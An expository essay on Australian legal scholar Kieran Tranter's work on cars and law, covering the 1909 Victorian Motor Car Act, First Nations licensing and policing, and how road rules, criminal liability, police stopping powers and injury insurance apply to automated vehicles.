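# Kieran Tranter on regulating automated vehicles in Australia

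## The car, the law and automation in Australia

Kieran Tranter is an Australian legal scholar who holds the Chair of Law, Technology and Future at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). Tranter has degrees in science and law, taught at the University of Notre Dame Australia from 1999 to 2002, joined Griffith Law School in Queensland in 2003, and was an associate professor there by 2016. Mark Brady, Tranter's main co-author on automated vehicles, wrote *Is Australian Law Adaptable to Automated Vehicles?* as a doctoral candidate at Griffith and worked at Charles Darwin University by 2023. Tranter also researches cars, policing and colonialism, and wrote *Unsettling Colonial Automobilities* (2023) with the criminologists Thalia Anthony and Harry Blagg and the health researcher Juanita Sherwood.

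An automated vehicle can drive without human help for all or part of a trip, using hardware and software known as an automated driving system (ADS). Australian legislators wrote their traffic law for human drivers, and Tranter examines what happens to that law when software takes over. Tranter came to this question already holding the view that law and technology have together shaped the car for more than a century.

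### Victoria's Motor Car Act 1909

Tranter set out this view most fully in "The History of the Haste-Wagons", a 2005 article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*. It discusses Victoria's Motor Car Act 1909, an early Australian motoring statute, and the "call for law", its subtitle's term for the public demand for legislation that a new machine provokes.

Two years later, in *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology*, Tranter (2007) summed up the finding that the Act was more than "a simplistic reaction to the motor vehicle". It also reflected public anxiety, the personalities of particular politicians, the English statutes available as templates, and lobbying by a young motoring club. Tranter traced both the wish for cars and the wish for a motor car act to a culture in which people celebrated technology as progress, already dreamed of mass motoring, and regarded statutes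 as the best and most modern way to govern.

Tranter also sets out his theory in the 2007 article, arguing that much legal writing on technology retells *Frankenstein*. A scientist makes a creature capable of good and evil, and society is helpless against it. Lawyers then add an ending in which law brings the creature under control. Tranter's example is an article on nanotechnology by the American lawyer Glenn Reynolds, who lists benefits and harms and then spends most of the paper choosing between prohibition, military restriction and licensing. Such writing makes law a second monster, because it treats law as raw power that has no good of its own and depends on a competent operator.

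As a remedy, Tranter proposed detailed history in the style of the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who traced how engineers, politicians, money and machinery together caused a planned transport system for Paris to fail over eighteen years. Latour had also written about the red dashboard light that flashes until the driver fastens the seat belt. Tranter added the ninety years of legal argument, which Latour left out, about whether the state, the manufacturer or the driver is liable for safety. On this account, law is already part of the car before the police enforce it on the road.

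According to the historian Rick Clapton's *Keeping Order* (2004), Victoria had at most a few hundred cars before 1905, and their owners came from the same social class as the members of parliament who would have to regulate them. The government's 1905 bill, he writes, followed Britain's Motor Car Act 1903, which required drivers to be at least seventeen and to hold a licence, made registration and number plates compulsory, and set speed limits of 20 miles per hour in the country and 10 in the city. The bill was defeated, but in its 1909 Act Victoria adopted the British legislation almost word for word.

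The model hardly changed between the two attempts, so changes to it can't explain the delay. Clapton attributes much of the delay to the influence of wealthy motorists, who had begun to organise. In December 1904, according to eMelbourne, 55 men met at the Port Phillip Hotel to form the club that became the Royal Automobile Club of Victoria. From the start, the club defended motorists against onerous taxes and rules.

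Existing law already applied to cars while parliament hesitated. The Police Offences Act 1890 forbade anyone to ride or drive "furiously" or "negligently" on a public street, whatever the vehicle. In August 1901 Jack Proctor, the general manager of the tyre company Dunlop, drove towards some horses that were crossing a road near Flemington racecourse. He slowed to about eight miles per hour but did not stop, and a nervous colt charged the car and broke a leg. The owner sued. Chief Justice John Madden, who admitted to knowing little about motor cars, asked for a demonstration outside the court, saw how well the car braked, and awarded the owner £250. Madden could apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care with little understanding of the car, because it was enough that the men in it knew they could stop at any moment and that it had frightened horses before.

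Clapton also records the limits of the old law. A constable said of motorists whom the police could not catch, "They simply smile at us as they rattle by". After Arthur Gaj became Melbourne's first motoring fatality in May 1904, the coroner recommended special regulations for the sake of both the public and motorists.

The two historians mostly agree on the causes but weigh them differently. Clapton's emphasis on class gives a clear explanation of why the 1905 bill failed, though class alone can't explain why resistance gave way four years later. Tranter's longer list of causes can accommodate both events, but it is harder to refute because the 2007 summary doesn't rank them.

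### Police, licences and colonial power

Laws requiring car registration and driver licensing also give police a reason to stop people, and Tranter's work with Anthony, Blagg and Sherwood examines that history. In the preface to their book, Anthony and colleagues trace Tranter's interest to the 1997 national report on the Stolen Generations, the First Nations children whom Australian authorities took from their families. Most of the survivors' stories included a memory of the motor vehicle that took them away.

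Anthony and Tranter (2019), in *Race, Australian Colonialism and Technologies of Mobility in Kalgoorlie*, examined the legal record of the death of Elijah Doughty, an Indigenous boy. In 2016 he was riding a small motorcycle in a reserve in Kalgoorlie-Boulder, Western Australia, when a non-Indigenous man in a large utility vehicle ran it over. Local social media had already carried racist hostility towards Indigenous children who moved about the town. Anthony and Tranter read the decisions on where to hold the trial and who could speak at it, and the pity people expressed for the driver, as signs of whose movement the law protects. Tarrant and Blake (2019), introducing the journal's *Special Issue*, quote the general thesis that technologies of movement can transform a society but "are often conservative" and keep existing power in place. The article documents how courts and the public reacted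 to this death, but one case cannot establish that thesis for Australian roads at large.

The book adds evidence from police chases, prison transport, sentencing remarks and film. Anthony and colleagues coin the word "necroautomobility" for the use of motor vehicles in the colonial oppression of First Nations peoples, adapting the philosopher Achille Mbembe's "necropolitics", the subjection of life to the power of death. Their cases include that of Mr Ward, a Ngaanyatjarra Elder who died of heat in the back of a prison van. They also describe the Northern Territory Intervention, a set of Commonwealth measures that brought more police into remote Aboriginal communities from 2007. An earlier study by Anthony and Blagg found that the Intervention led to a significant rise in the criminalisation of First Nations people for minor traffic offences.

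The same vehicles also had other uses. In the 1980s Elders in central Australia began night patrols, which drive people home safely, respond first to disputes and uphold cultural protocols. Warlpiri bush mechanics rebuild broken cars from whatever is at hand, which also helps stop police from seizing them as unroadworthy. The authors therefore attribute the harm to how people use the machine rather than to the machine itself, which connects the book to the older argument about the 1909 Act.

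The claim is easiest to measure in driver licensing. *Driver Licences, Diversionary Programs and Transport Justice for First Nations Peoples* (Masterton, Brady and colleagues, including Tranter, 2023) describes how an ordinary safety rule can lead to prison. People in remote areas have to drive because there is no public transport. To get a licence, they need identity documents they may lack and must pass a knowledge test that is typically in English. In the late 2000s, some states also introduced logbooks that require up to 120 hours of supervised practice. Where road authority staff visit once a year or less, someone who misses the visit because of a funeral may have to wait for the next one. So people drive unlicensed, and police stop First Nations drivers more often than others. People can also lose their licence over unpaid fines, including fines unrelated to driving.

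The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) reported that in 2013 fewer than half of eligible Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people held a driver's licence, compared with 70% of the non-Indigenous population. Masterton (2024) wrote in *First Nations people are 3 times more likely to die* that about one in 20 Aboriginal people in jail is there for unlicensed driving or another licence offence.

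Masterton and colleagues searched public documents up to June 2022 and found very few programs that divert offenders from ordinary sentencing and help them get a licence. Some licensing programs exclude people with a record of traffic offences. Masterton and colleagues present Driving Change, a New South Wales scheme that provides volunteer driving mentors and arranges payment plans for fines, as a model. A document search can miss informal local help, as they acknowledge, but people who need a licence would also have trouble finding it.

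### From road rule to software

In *The Challenges of Autonomous Motor Vehicles for Queensland Road and Criminal Laws* (2016), Tranter considered cars that drive themselves. Queensland's speed rule prohibits "a driver" from exceeding the limit, and a person can know the rule and still break it. Where software does all the driving, Tranter expected programmers to write the content of the road rules into the vehicle. The rules would then change from laws directed to humans into code that governs how the car moves. Tranter regards this change as a hallmark of the digital age.

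The same article also argues that current road rules would lose much of their purpose once every vehicle communicates constantly with the others and with the road. Traffic lights, stop signs, lane markings and giving way to the right all exist because humans need simple conventions for taking turns. A connected network could decide which vehicle has priority from moment to moment, based on speed, direction and destination. Driver licensing could also end.

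These two predictions apply to different periods. Coding the existing rules into cars makes sense while cars share the road with people, but abolishing the rules makes sense only when nobody drives. The second period looks distant. Tranter cited pledges by Nissan and General Motors to sell fully autonomous cars by 2020, but the Australian Government says on its automated vehicles page that such vehicles are on trial in Australia and not yet commercially available.

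Even the first step is easier for some rules than for others. A speed limit is a number, but Queensland also makes it an offence to drive "without due care and attention". A programmer would have to decide what that requires at each junction before a court considered it, so manufacturers would take over some of the interpretation of traffic law from magistrates.

### What "law lags behind technology" leaves out

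The common account is that technology races ahead and law must catch up. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, treats the race as a metaphor and points out that not every new technology generates litigation or legal scholarship. Goding and Tranter (2021), in *'The machine runs itself'*, place the catch-up story in a field with "a tendency towards the dramatic". From their study of Australian law on embryos and human cloning, they describe law-making as a largely automated process in which technical experts manage competing values. This extends Bennett Moses's argument, because law and technology are not separate competitors in a race if law-making is itself a technology.

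Tranter's view explains things that the lag account misses. Victoria copied the British Act of 1903 six years later, but that lag doesn't explain why a bill on the same model failed in 1905. The licensing research is a harder case for the lag account, because the problem it found came from rules that had been kept up to date. Road authorities had modernised them with staged licences and long logbooks, which made them harder for people in remote communities to satisfy.

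Tranter does find real gaps in the law. In 2016, Tranter read Queensland's ban on holding a "mobile phone" at the wheel as not covering tablets or smart watches. A rule that names one device becomes obsolete when the device does. The whole article audits existing law against a coming technology, finds much of it adaptable, and recommends reforms so that Queensland can enjoy the benefits. This is close to the genre of catch-up writing that Tranter had criticised nine years earlier. The two positions are consistent, since gaps can exist without accounting for the shape laws take. But the historical view is more useful for explaining who wanted a law and who bears its burden than for telling a drafter which words to change.

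### Levels of automation and Australian road law

Drafters need terms for how much of the driving the machine does. They usually use the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which sorts vehicles into six levels. The examples below are the Australian Government's, and the last column gives the approximate equivalent on an older American scale.

| SAE level | Name | Example | Older US scale |
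|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Lane departure warning | 0 |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Lane keeping or adaptive cruise control | 1 |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Both of these at once | 2 |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic jam chauffeur, with a person ready to take over on request | 3 |
| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi with limitations | no exact match |
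| 5 | Full driving automation | Local driverless taxi without limitations | 4 |

Only levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving. At level 2 and below the human remains responsible for the driving, however much the car assists.

The last column matters for reading Tranter's 2016 article, which uses a scale of 0 to 4 that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published in 2013. Level 4 on that scale is a vehicle that drives itself for the entire journey and can travel empty, so it corresponds roughly to SAE level 5. A reader who takes the article's "level 4" in the SAE sense will picture a taxi confined to one district, and will think Tranter's boldest predictions are about a less capable vehicle than Tranter meant.

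The Commonwealth sets the standards for these vehicles when a supplier first brings them to market, chiefly under the Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018, while states and territories license drivers and make the road rules. Queensland, for instance, has one regulation for road rules and another for licences, while its drink-driving offences are in a 1995 Act and dangerous driving is covered by its Criminal Code.

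The National Transport Commission (NTC), which develops national transport law reform, maintains the Australian Road Rules, a model text meant to keep road rules consistent across the states. Tranter notes that Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, Tasmania and South Australia have enacted it directly, so that even the numbering matches. The Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory adopt it through their own regulations. Only Western Australia's rules do not derive directly from it.

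Because of this near-uniformity, Tranter studies one state closely and applies the results to the rest. The method suits the road rules well but needs more care with serious crime. Queensland has a criminal code, while Tarrant and Blake point out that New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia remain common law jurisdictions.

The split also complicates reform, because a Commonwealth standard can set the requirements an automated car must meet to be sold but cannot change the word "driver" in the road rules of eight states and territories. The Australian Government therefore plans a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL) and matching changes to state and territory legislation. It states that current law does not allow automated vehicles to be used on public roads.

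## Who counts as the driver

In the 2016 article on Queensland law, Tranter asks whether the person inside an automated car would get the ticket if police caught the car breaking a road rule. Queensland's road rules impose duties on the driver. Rule 67, for example, requires the driver to stop before the line at a stop sign. Rule 16 defines a driver as "the person who is driving a vehicle", and driving includes being "in control of" it. When an ADS does the steering, accelerating and braking, the occupant is not the driver because they are not in control. The vehicle is in control, but neither it nor its software is a person, so it is not the driver either, and neither the occupant nor the vehicle would get the ticket.

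The premise about persons is the least secure. The road rules do not define "person", and Queensland's Acts Interpretation Act 1954 defines it to include corporations as well as individuals. Tranter infers that the road rules tacitly use the word to mean a human being, which is narrower than the Act's definition. Software is not a person under any reading of the Act, so the car cannot be the driver. But a company could fit the definition, and five years later Tranter and two co-authors considered whether the company behind an ADS might be the driver.

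Tranter bases the meaning of driving on *Tink v Francis*, a 1983 Victorian decision that courts in other states have followed. Chief Justice Young treated the matter as a question of fact, which often depends on how far the person was relying on "the driver's controls". Young added that the ordinary meaning of "drives" includes "some control of the propulsive force" that would move the car. Tranter draws a practical test from this, which is to find out who was responsible for the steering, the accelerator and the brake.

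Under that test, everyone in a level 5 car is a passenger. Almost the only road rules that would still apply to them are those on wearing seatbelts and riding in a part of the vehicle designed for people. They would not need a licence, because the licensing offence applies to a person who drives.

However, a prosecutor could use Young's remark about propulsive force to argue that a passenger who presses a start button has "some control", because the button sets the car going, even though the passenger uses none of the ordinary controls. Tranter does not take up this reading. The test is one of fact and degree, so a court could decide either way.

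### The blocked intersection

The problem arises as early as level 3, while there is still a person in the driver's seat. In Tranter's example, a person in heavy traffic switches on a traffic-jam mode, in which the car follows the vehicle ahead and brakes when it brakes. At level 3 the person may give their full attention to something else. The vehicle ahead stops suddenly, and the car halts in a blocked intersection. Rule 128 forbids drivers to enter an intersection they cannot drive through because it, or the road beyond, is blocked. The person did not decide to enter, and the car cannot be a driver, so nobody has committed the offence.

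Rule 128 prohibits entering a blocked intersection. If the car entered while the way was clear and then braked for a hazard, there may have been no breach, whoever was driving. The example therefore shows the gap only if the intersection was already blocked when the software took the car in.

In their 2016 *Submission to the Staysafe (Road Safety) Committee of NSW*, Tranter and Brady made the same argument about New South Wales, whose rule 128 has the same wording, and extended it to level 4. They were less consistent about phones, suggesting that a "driver" in a level 5 car might be free to use a tablet but would breach rule 300 by touching a mobile phone. If their main argument is right, this person is not a driver and rule 300 does not apply.

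Switching the automation on may also be an offence in itself. Under rule 297(1), a driver must not drive without "proper control" of the vehicle, and a court could decide that someone with their hands off the wheel and eyes off the road lacks it. Queensland's careless driving offence could be read the same way. Tranter found little guidance on what proper control means. In *Mylrea v Nye* (1996), Justice Demack thought that driving into an area without being able to see was a failure of proper control, but that case concerned civil liability and did not apply rule 297 directly.

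These two problems cannot both arise at the same moment, because only a driver can breach rule 297 by driving without proper control. At level 2 the person remains the driver, so there is someone to ticket, but they risk breaching rule 297. At level 3 the result depends on which moment a court considers. The person was presumably still driving when they pressed the button, but perhaps not ten seconds later.

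### In charge without driving

Queensland's drink-driving offences apply more widely than its road rules. They cover an intoxicated person who drives a vehicle, attempts to put it in motion, or is "in charge of" it. Trying to start the car with the wrong key counts as an attempt. Being in charge covers much more. Tranter explains that the Queensland Supreme Court linked it to responsibility for the vehicle in *Kunze v Vowles* (1955), and that an intoxicated person gives up that responsibility only by passing it to someone else. In *Hayes v Wilson* (1984), Chief Justice Campbell described the person in charge as the one "with the capacity of driving it or putting it in motion". Queensland law also presumes that anyone who appears to have custody or management of a vehicle is in charge of it, unless evidence shows otherwise.

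On Tranter's reading, a drunk person riding home alone in a level 5 car is not driving, but commits an offence because they can set the car in motion and appear to have custody of it. The law protects some people who sleep off their drinking in a car, but only if the car is safely parked. The same person would commit no offence by taking a taxi. Tranter also used the taxi comparison in a short article for Griffith University, and expected "a more serious discussion" of the question as the technology became more common and competent. For levels 2 and 3, Tranter thinks the existing law is right, because the person may have to take over.

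Tranter notes *Eggmolesse v Bruce* (2009), in which the court found that a mechanic who put an arm through the window to start a vehicle was not in charge of it. A defence lawyer could use the case to argue that being able to start a vehicle is not always enough to be in charge of it. The defence would have more difficulty with the rule about giving responsibility to another. A sober friend can take over responsibility for a car, but an ADS presumably cannot, for the same reason that it cannot be a driver. A drunk passenger could therefore be convicted because of the same definition that protects an occupant from a speeding ticket.

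In *Changing Driving Laws to Support Automated Vehicles*, the National Transport Commission concluded that alcohol and drug offences should not apply to passengers in a dedicated automated vehicle, but should apply to a person who starts an automated vehicle that has manual controls.

### The Californian operator

Tranter proposed closing the gaps in the road rules with a definition that California enacted in 2012. It defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who causes the technology to engage. Queensland would then count the operator as a driver, so whoever switched on the traffic-jam mode would be responsible for the blocked intersection. That person would also count as having proper control, so switching on the system would no longer risk breaching rule 297. Tranter and Brady told the New South Wales committee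 that the amendment could update the rules "without any further widespread changes".

The definition suits level 2, where the person is supposed to be watching anyway. It fits level 3 less well, because the article describes the attraction of level 3 as being able to stop watching. Tranter argued that a person who remained legally the driver would stay aware enough to step in when the car was about to break a rule, but someone who has to look out for breaches gets little more from a level 3 car than from a level 2 one.

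At level 5, the remedy does not help a drunk person travelling alone, who was already in charge of the vehicle and would now also be its driver. Tranter left drink-driving law to be reformed later, if people came to accept the cars as safe and reliable.

The new definition could leave passengers without a licence worse off. Under the existing definitions, they need no licence to travel in a level 5 car. Tranter acknowledged that if Queensland extended the new definition to licensing, at least one occupant would have to hold one. People who cannot drive, who have the most to gain from a self-driving car, could then not use one without a licensed companion. They would include people in remote communities, whose difficulties in getting a licence Tranter later studied. Parliament could confine the definition to the road rules, but the same person would then be a driver under one law and a passenger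 under another.

Driverless taxis raise a further difficulty. If nobody is in the driver's seat and a passenger taps a button to begin the ride, the passenger may well be the one who "causes" the technology to engage. On a literal reading, the passenger would then be responsible for the car's speed.

Tranter wanted users to be liable at level 5 because they would then expect manufacturers to program the cars to follow the road rules. User liability puts pressure on manufacturers only through customers, who cannot inspect the software. The Australian Government now plans to make a company responsible for the safety of each ADS. Brady and Tranter supported this approach in *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms* (2024).

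### Whether driverless cars are already legal

Tranter found "no immediate obstacle" in Queensland's road or criminal law to a fully driverless car on the road. The road rules treat vehicles and drivers as separate things, and no general provision requires vehicles on the road to have drivers. By contrast, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have ratified, provides that "every moving vehicle shall have a driver". Tranter's finding seems to contradict the Australian Government's statement that current law keeps automated vehicles off public roads.

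The two statements probably differ because they cover different bodies of law. Tranter examined one state's driving rules and criminal offences, and found that they did not address cars without drivers. The Australian Government was describing the whole regulatory framework, including the Commonwealth's vehicle standards, although it cites no particular provision. A car can comply with every road rule and still lack the approvals it needs. The law has also changed since Tranter's article appeared in 2016. The Commonwealth passed the Road Vehicle Standards Act in 2018, and by 2021 Victoria had legislated for permits to operate automated vehicles.

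Tranter calls the situation "untenable" because driverless cars would share the road with human drivers, who need them to behave predictably. Tranter does not present the finding as encouragement to put driverless cars on the road.

### Powers to stop a driver

The same gap affects police at the roadside. Brady, Tranter and Bennett (2021) called it the "driver dilemma" in *Applicability of State and Territory Roadside Enforcement Powers to Automated Vehicles*, a report for the National Transport Commission. Two researchers separately searched the main policing and traffic legislation of every state and territory and found no general power to stop vehicles. Officers instead rely on various powers that cover safety risks, suspected crimes and the enforcement of transport law.

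Most of these powers let an officer direct the driver. Section 40H of South Australia's Road Traffic Act 1961, for example, allows an authorised officer to direct "the driver of a vehicle to stop the vehicle". If an ADS is driving, nobody fits that description, so the officer formally has no power. Brady and colleagues distinguish this legal problem from the technical problem of how an officer communicates with an ADS. A car might recognise a siren even when the officer has no legal authority to stop it.

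Brady and colleagues also looked in existing law for ways around the problem. Some powers extend to owners and passengers, and powers over heavy vehicles often extend to operators. They argue that at level 3 an officer could treat the person in the driver's seat as the driver, because that person must be ready to take over and can stop the car at once. They apply this argument only to roadside powers, not to the road rules or liability, so it does not settle who gets the ticket at the blocked intersection.

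Another argument again relies on the meaning of "person". If a corporation is a person, the company responsible for an ADS could be the driver even though the ADS could not. Brady and colleagues consider this a strong argument, particularly for investigative powers, because those powers exist to protect safety and the company would have a duty to keep the ADS safe. It is less useful when an officer signals to a car by hand, since the company is not there to see it.

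Police can also use reasonable force, and Brady and colleagues point out that the provisions allowing this refer to persons or individuals and so cover the occupants of an automated car. But in New South Wales and Queensland the law permits force in support of another function or power, so the right to use force may not let an officer stop a car they otherwise have no power to stop.

Some states have legislated directly. Victoria deems the ADS permit holder to be the driver while a vehicle is in automated mode. If someone uses an automated vehicle outside a permit, the driver is the person in the driver seat or anyone with control over the driving. That second provision depends on a seat and controls that a level 5 car may not have. New South Wales allows its minister to name the driver for a particular trial, and the minister can choose "no person". Brady and colleagues found no sign that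 any minister had made such an order.

In 2025 Brady and co-authors from QUT and the University of Newcastle published an article in *Computer Law & Security Review* on powers to stop vehicles. They found that most of these powers in Australia depend on a human driver, according to Charles Darwin University's *But officer, I wasn't driving!* (2025). Their examples include road traffic laws in South Australia and Queensland, which both define a driver as a person. Dudley-Nicholson quotes their conclusion that an ADS "cannot be a driver for the purposes of Australian road traffic laws" in *Aussie road rules are not ready for self-driving cars*, a report for the news agency AAP.

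The article finds a model in passenger transport law. New South Wales legislation on taxis and hire vehicles, for instance, allows officers to stop a motor vehicle whoever is driving it. This vehicle-centred power works even if there is no driver. Charles Darwin University quotes Brady as explaining that legislators created such powers where there were strong public policy reasons to stop vehicles "irrespective of the driver's conduct". Brady recommends using passenger transport law as a template for road traffic law. The conference paper *Roadside Enforcement Powers and Automated Vehicles* similarly argues for stopping powers in the European Union that do not require a driver to have done anything wrong.

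This proposal would direct the power at the vehicle and remove the need for police to suspect a wrong. Only the first change is needed to solve the driver dilemma. Brady and colleagues observed that powers over private cars are narrow because the law respects the car as private property, while the public interest in safe passenger transport justifies wider powers. Applying the taxi rule to every car would let police stop people without suspecting a wrong, which is a concern because they already stop First Nations drivers more often than others.

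Legislators could make one change without the other. Under section 120C of the Northern Territory's Police Administration Act 1978, which Brady and colleagues quote, police may "stop, detain, and search" a vehicle only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it contains dangerous drugs or the means to make them. The power refers to the vehicle but still requires suspicion. Traffic laws written in the same way would let an officer stop an automated car, though they would not determine who should receive the ticket.

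## Who answers for crashes, offences and hacking

When a self-driving car injures someone, criminal law deals with punishing any wrongdoer, compulsory insurance with compensation for treatment and lost wages, and computer crime law with any outsider who tampered with the software. These laws operate separately, so a victim can be entitled to compensation even if nobody is guilty of an offence. Tranter discussed punishment and tampering, but not civil liability, in the 2016 article on Queensland, and wrote about civil liability with co-authors a year later.

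### Dangerous driving without a driver

Queensland's main offence for seriously bad driving is section 328A of its Criminal Code, which applies to a person who "operates" a vehicle dangerously. The basic maximum sentence is three years in prison, rising to ten if someone dies or suffers grievous bodily harm. Tranter describes it as a strict liability offence, so the prosecution need not prove that the person meant to drive dangerously. A level 5 car in working order should never drive that way, so Tranter considers one that malfunctions, perhaps from a bug or a false sensor reading, and asks whether the occupant has operated it.

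The Code does not specify how much control over a vehicle counts as operating it. Judges have rarely had to decide this, because the accused is usually behind the wheel. Tranter finds an outer limit in *R v Covington* (2003), in which a passenger was convicted under section 328A after throwing bottles from a moving vehicle towards the one behind and contributing to its crash. On Tranter's reading, a person who never touches the controls can operate a vehicle, but only by doing something unsafe, which someone who merely sits in a malfunctioning car has not done.

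*Covington* is weak support for this reading. As Tranter notes, the Court of Appeal was reviewing only the sentence, and nobody disputed that the passenger had operated a vehicle. Section 328A also covers a person who "in any way interferes with the operation of" a vehicle. Tranter's quotation omits these words, which fit bottle-throwing better than "operates" does. If the conviction rested on them, the case does little to establish what an occupant must do to operate a car.

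A prosecutor could also rely on the plain meaning of "operate", since a person who gets in and starts the journey might well be said to operate the car. Tranter accepts this possibility and turns to two excuses in the Code. Section 23 excuses a person for an event they did not intend or foresee, and that an ordinary person would not reasonably have foreseen. Section 24 excuses an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, which here would be the belief that the car was safe.

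If the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, an occupant who had no warning of a fault could probably use either excuse. If the dashboard had reported a failed sensor that morning and the occupant set off anyway, neither excuse would help, and Tranter thinks setting off could be the unsafe act that *Covington* seems to require. There is little precedent for this. In *R v Quinlan* (1994) the driver knew that all four tyres were bald, but the court treated this as one element of the offence alongside speed and alcohol. In its 2024 consultation paper on safety reforms, the National Transport Commission planned a more direct rule, under which people commit an offence if they let an ADS drive when they know, or must have realised, that it is unsafe.

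The occupant has more ways to commit the offence when the car is less automated. At level 3, according to Tranter, they can commit it by switching the system on in conditions it was not built for, or by failing to take over when it disengages or begins to fail. At level 2, the occupant is operating the car the whole time because they have to supervise and correct it.

### Convicting the company

Queensland courts can convict corporations and fine them where a human offender would go to prison. A manufacturer whose hardware and software control the car could therefore be the "person" who operates it. Tranter says the "person" could also be the service centre that last updated the system or the companies that supplied its parts.

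A company acts only through people, however, so a prosecutor has to show that their acts count as the company's own. For state offences, Queensland uses a common law test based on the company's "directing mind and will", which usually means its board and chief executive. What employees do counts if they are following directions from those leaders. Tranter argues that a company could be guilty if the malfunction came from staff designing, building and programming cars as the company had directed.

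It is hard to decide what counts as a direction. A board that tells its engineers to build a car that drives safely has not told anyone to write the faulty line of code. If the general instruction is enough, a prosecutor can trace almost any defect to the board. But if the prosecutor has to connect the board to the particular fault, most cases will fail, because many teams and suppliers share the work. Tranter does not settle which is required, or consider whether a company that tested its software carefully could use the same excuses as the occupant. Tranter also calls it "highly unclear" whether the authorities would prosecute a manufacturer at all.

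The Commission's 2024 proposals would largely avoid the problem. If an ADS broke a traffic law, police or road authorities would notify the responsible company and a national regulator, and the regulator could treat the breach as a failure of the company's safety duties. The Commission doubted that fines designed for human drivers would deter a company. Brady and Tranter raised a related doubt about criminal offences in their 2024 submission, where they observed that misleading claims about a car's abilities are harder to prosecute effectively when the offence requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and often proof of intent.

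### An injured pedestrian in two states

Australians rely on motor accident injury insurance, which every registered vehicle must carry, to pay hospital bills after a crash. In *Automated vehicles and Australian personal injury compensation schemes*, published in the *Torts Law Journal* in 2017, Tranter, Mark Brady, Kylie Burns and Tania Leiman argued that people hurt by automated vehicles could receive less compensation than other crash victims, or none. Some would fall outside old and narrow definitions of an accident, and others would be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. Tranter and his colleagues called for new definitions, and doubted that fault could remain a workable basis for liability once vehicles were highly automated.

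How much this matters depends on where the crash happens. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, lists the schemes in Queensland, Western Australia and South Australia as fault-based. Victoria, Tasmania, New South Wales and, since 2020, the Australian Capital Territory have hybrid schemes, which mostly pay regardless of fault but leave some room to sue. The Northern Territory's scheme is purely no-fault.

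Suppose a level 5 car fails to recognise a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. In Queensland, according to Mondaq's *When good cars turn bad*, she can claim damages if she proves that the car's owner or driver was negligent. If a person had been driving, she would say that they failed to look, and the insurer would probably pay. But this car has no driver, and its owner was not negligent unless they were careless, for example by ignoring a recall. If the owner did everything properly, she may have to pursue the company behind the software in negligence or under consumer law, and show what went wrong inside a system she cannot inspect. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Navigating liability* makes the same comparison using a collision at a roundabout, where the injured motorist would have had a claim if the person in the other car had been driving.

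In Victoria, the Transport Accident Commission would pay for the treatment of a woman injured in an automated vehicle crash whoever was at fault, so she would not need to explain the software's mistake. She would still have to show that the scheme covers the crash. The state's Transport Accident Act 1986 covers incidents "directly caused by the driving of" a vehicle, and her claim could fail if only a person can drive. A court would have good reason to read "driving" broadly, given the purpose of the Act. If her injury were serious and she sued for further damages at common law, she would have to prove fault.

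In Queensland, she could be in a better position if her injury were worse, because the National Injury Insurance Scheme covers "catastrophic" injuries across the country regardless of fault. Soh notes that this category is narrow and includes injuries such as spinal cord damage and permanent blindness. The gap that Brady and colleagues identified is therefore widest for people with costly but not catastrophic injuries, such as a broken leg.

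Soh disputes that fault-based law is so poorly equipped. Soh argues that courts have always based liability for road accidents on control, in the sense of influence over risk rather than physically driving the vehicle. An employer can control an employee without dictating every movement. Similarly, manufacturers, developers, fleet operators and users can each control some of the risk that an automated vehicle creates, and a court can ask whether they managed it carefully.

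This gives the pedestrian someone to sue, but not the quick insurance payment she would have received after an ordinary crash, because she must still work out which company controlled the risk that injured her. Soh responds better to the claim that courts could not assign fault than to the complaint about unequal treatment.

### What governments have agreed and enacted

The National Transport Commission's *Motor Accident Injury Insurance and Automated Vehicles* (2018) addressed the same problem a year after the *Torts Law Journal* article. After consultation, its 2019 paper of the same title identified obstacles similar to those Brady and colleagues had described: definitions written without an ADS in mind, rules that required someone to be at fault, and schemes designed for human error rather than faulty products.

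The Commission considered six options, including leaving the law unchanged, excluding these crashes from the schemes and creating a separate scheme for automated vehicles. Almost everyone it consulted preferred expanding the existing schemes to cover injuries caused while an ADS is engaged. The guiding principle was that "no person is better or worse off, financially or procedurally" than someone hurt by a human driver. The pedestrian in Queensland would then claim from the car's insurer as she would after any other crash.

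The Commission's aim was narrower than the change contemplated in the 2017 article, in which Brady and colleagues questioned whether fault could remain the basis of liability. The Commission left each state's scheme in place and sought equal treatment within it. A pedestrian in Queensland could therefore still receive less compensation than one in Victoria, as can happen now. The narrower aim was easier for eight governments to accept, and the Commission's respondents thought it proportionate while automated vehicles remained a small part of the fleet.

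Transport ministers agreed to the plan in August 2019, and the National Transport Commission expected state and territory parliaments to legislate by late 2021, but they did not meet that timetable. In its 2024 consultation paper, the Commission wrote that governments still had to review recovery rights and work out how to include these injuries. The ministers responsible for the insurance schemes also had to endorse the plan through the Board of Treasurers. According to the Commission's *Our previous work on the automated vehicle regulatory framework*, a working group of treasury officials is considering the options and will report to the Board, and provisions to let victims into the schemes are to follow the Board's decision. South Australia had taken a smaller step in 2016, when an amendment brought vehicles on trial within its civil liability scheme.

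The delay is becoming more important because transport ministers agreed in November 2025 to allow automated vehicles in selected locations from 2027. The National Transport Commission says this timeline depends on each state and territory updating its laws. Insurance is among the areas that still need work. If a state allowed the vehicles before changing its insurance scheme, the first people they injured would have to rely on the old definitions.

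### Recovering the cost from manufacturers

Under the 2019 plan, the insurer would pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, which in a software failure would often be a company. If insurers couldn't recover the money, vehicle owners would pay for defective software through their premiums, including owners of old cars with no automation. The Commission's principles assign the cost to those who can best control the risk, and a company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to fix them. The company may raise its prices in response, but the cost would then fall on the people who buy automation.

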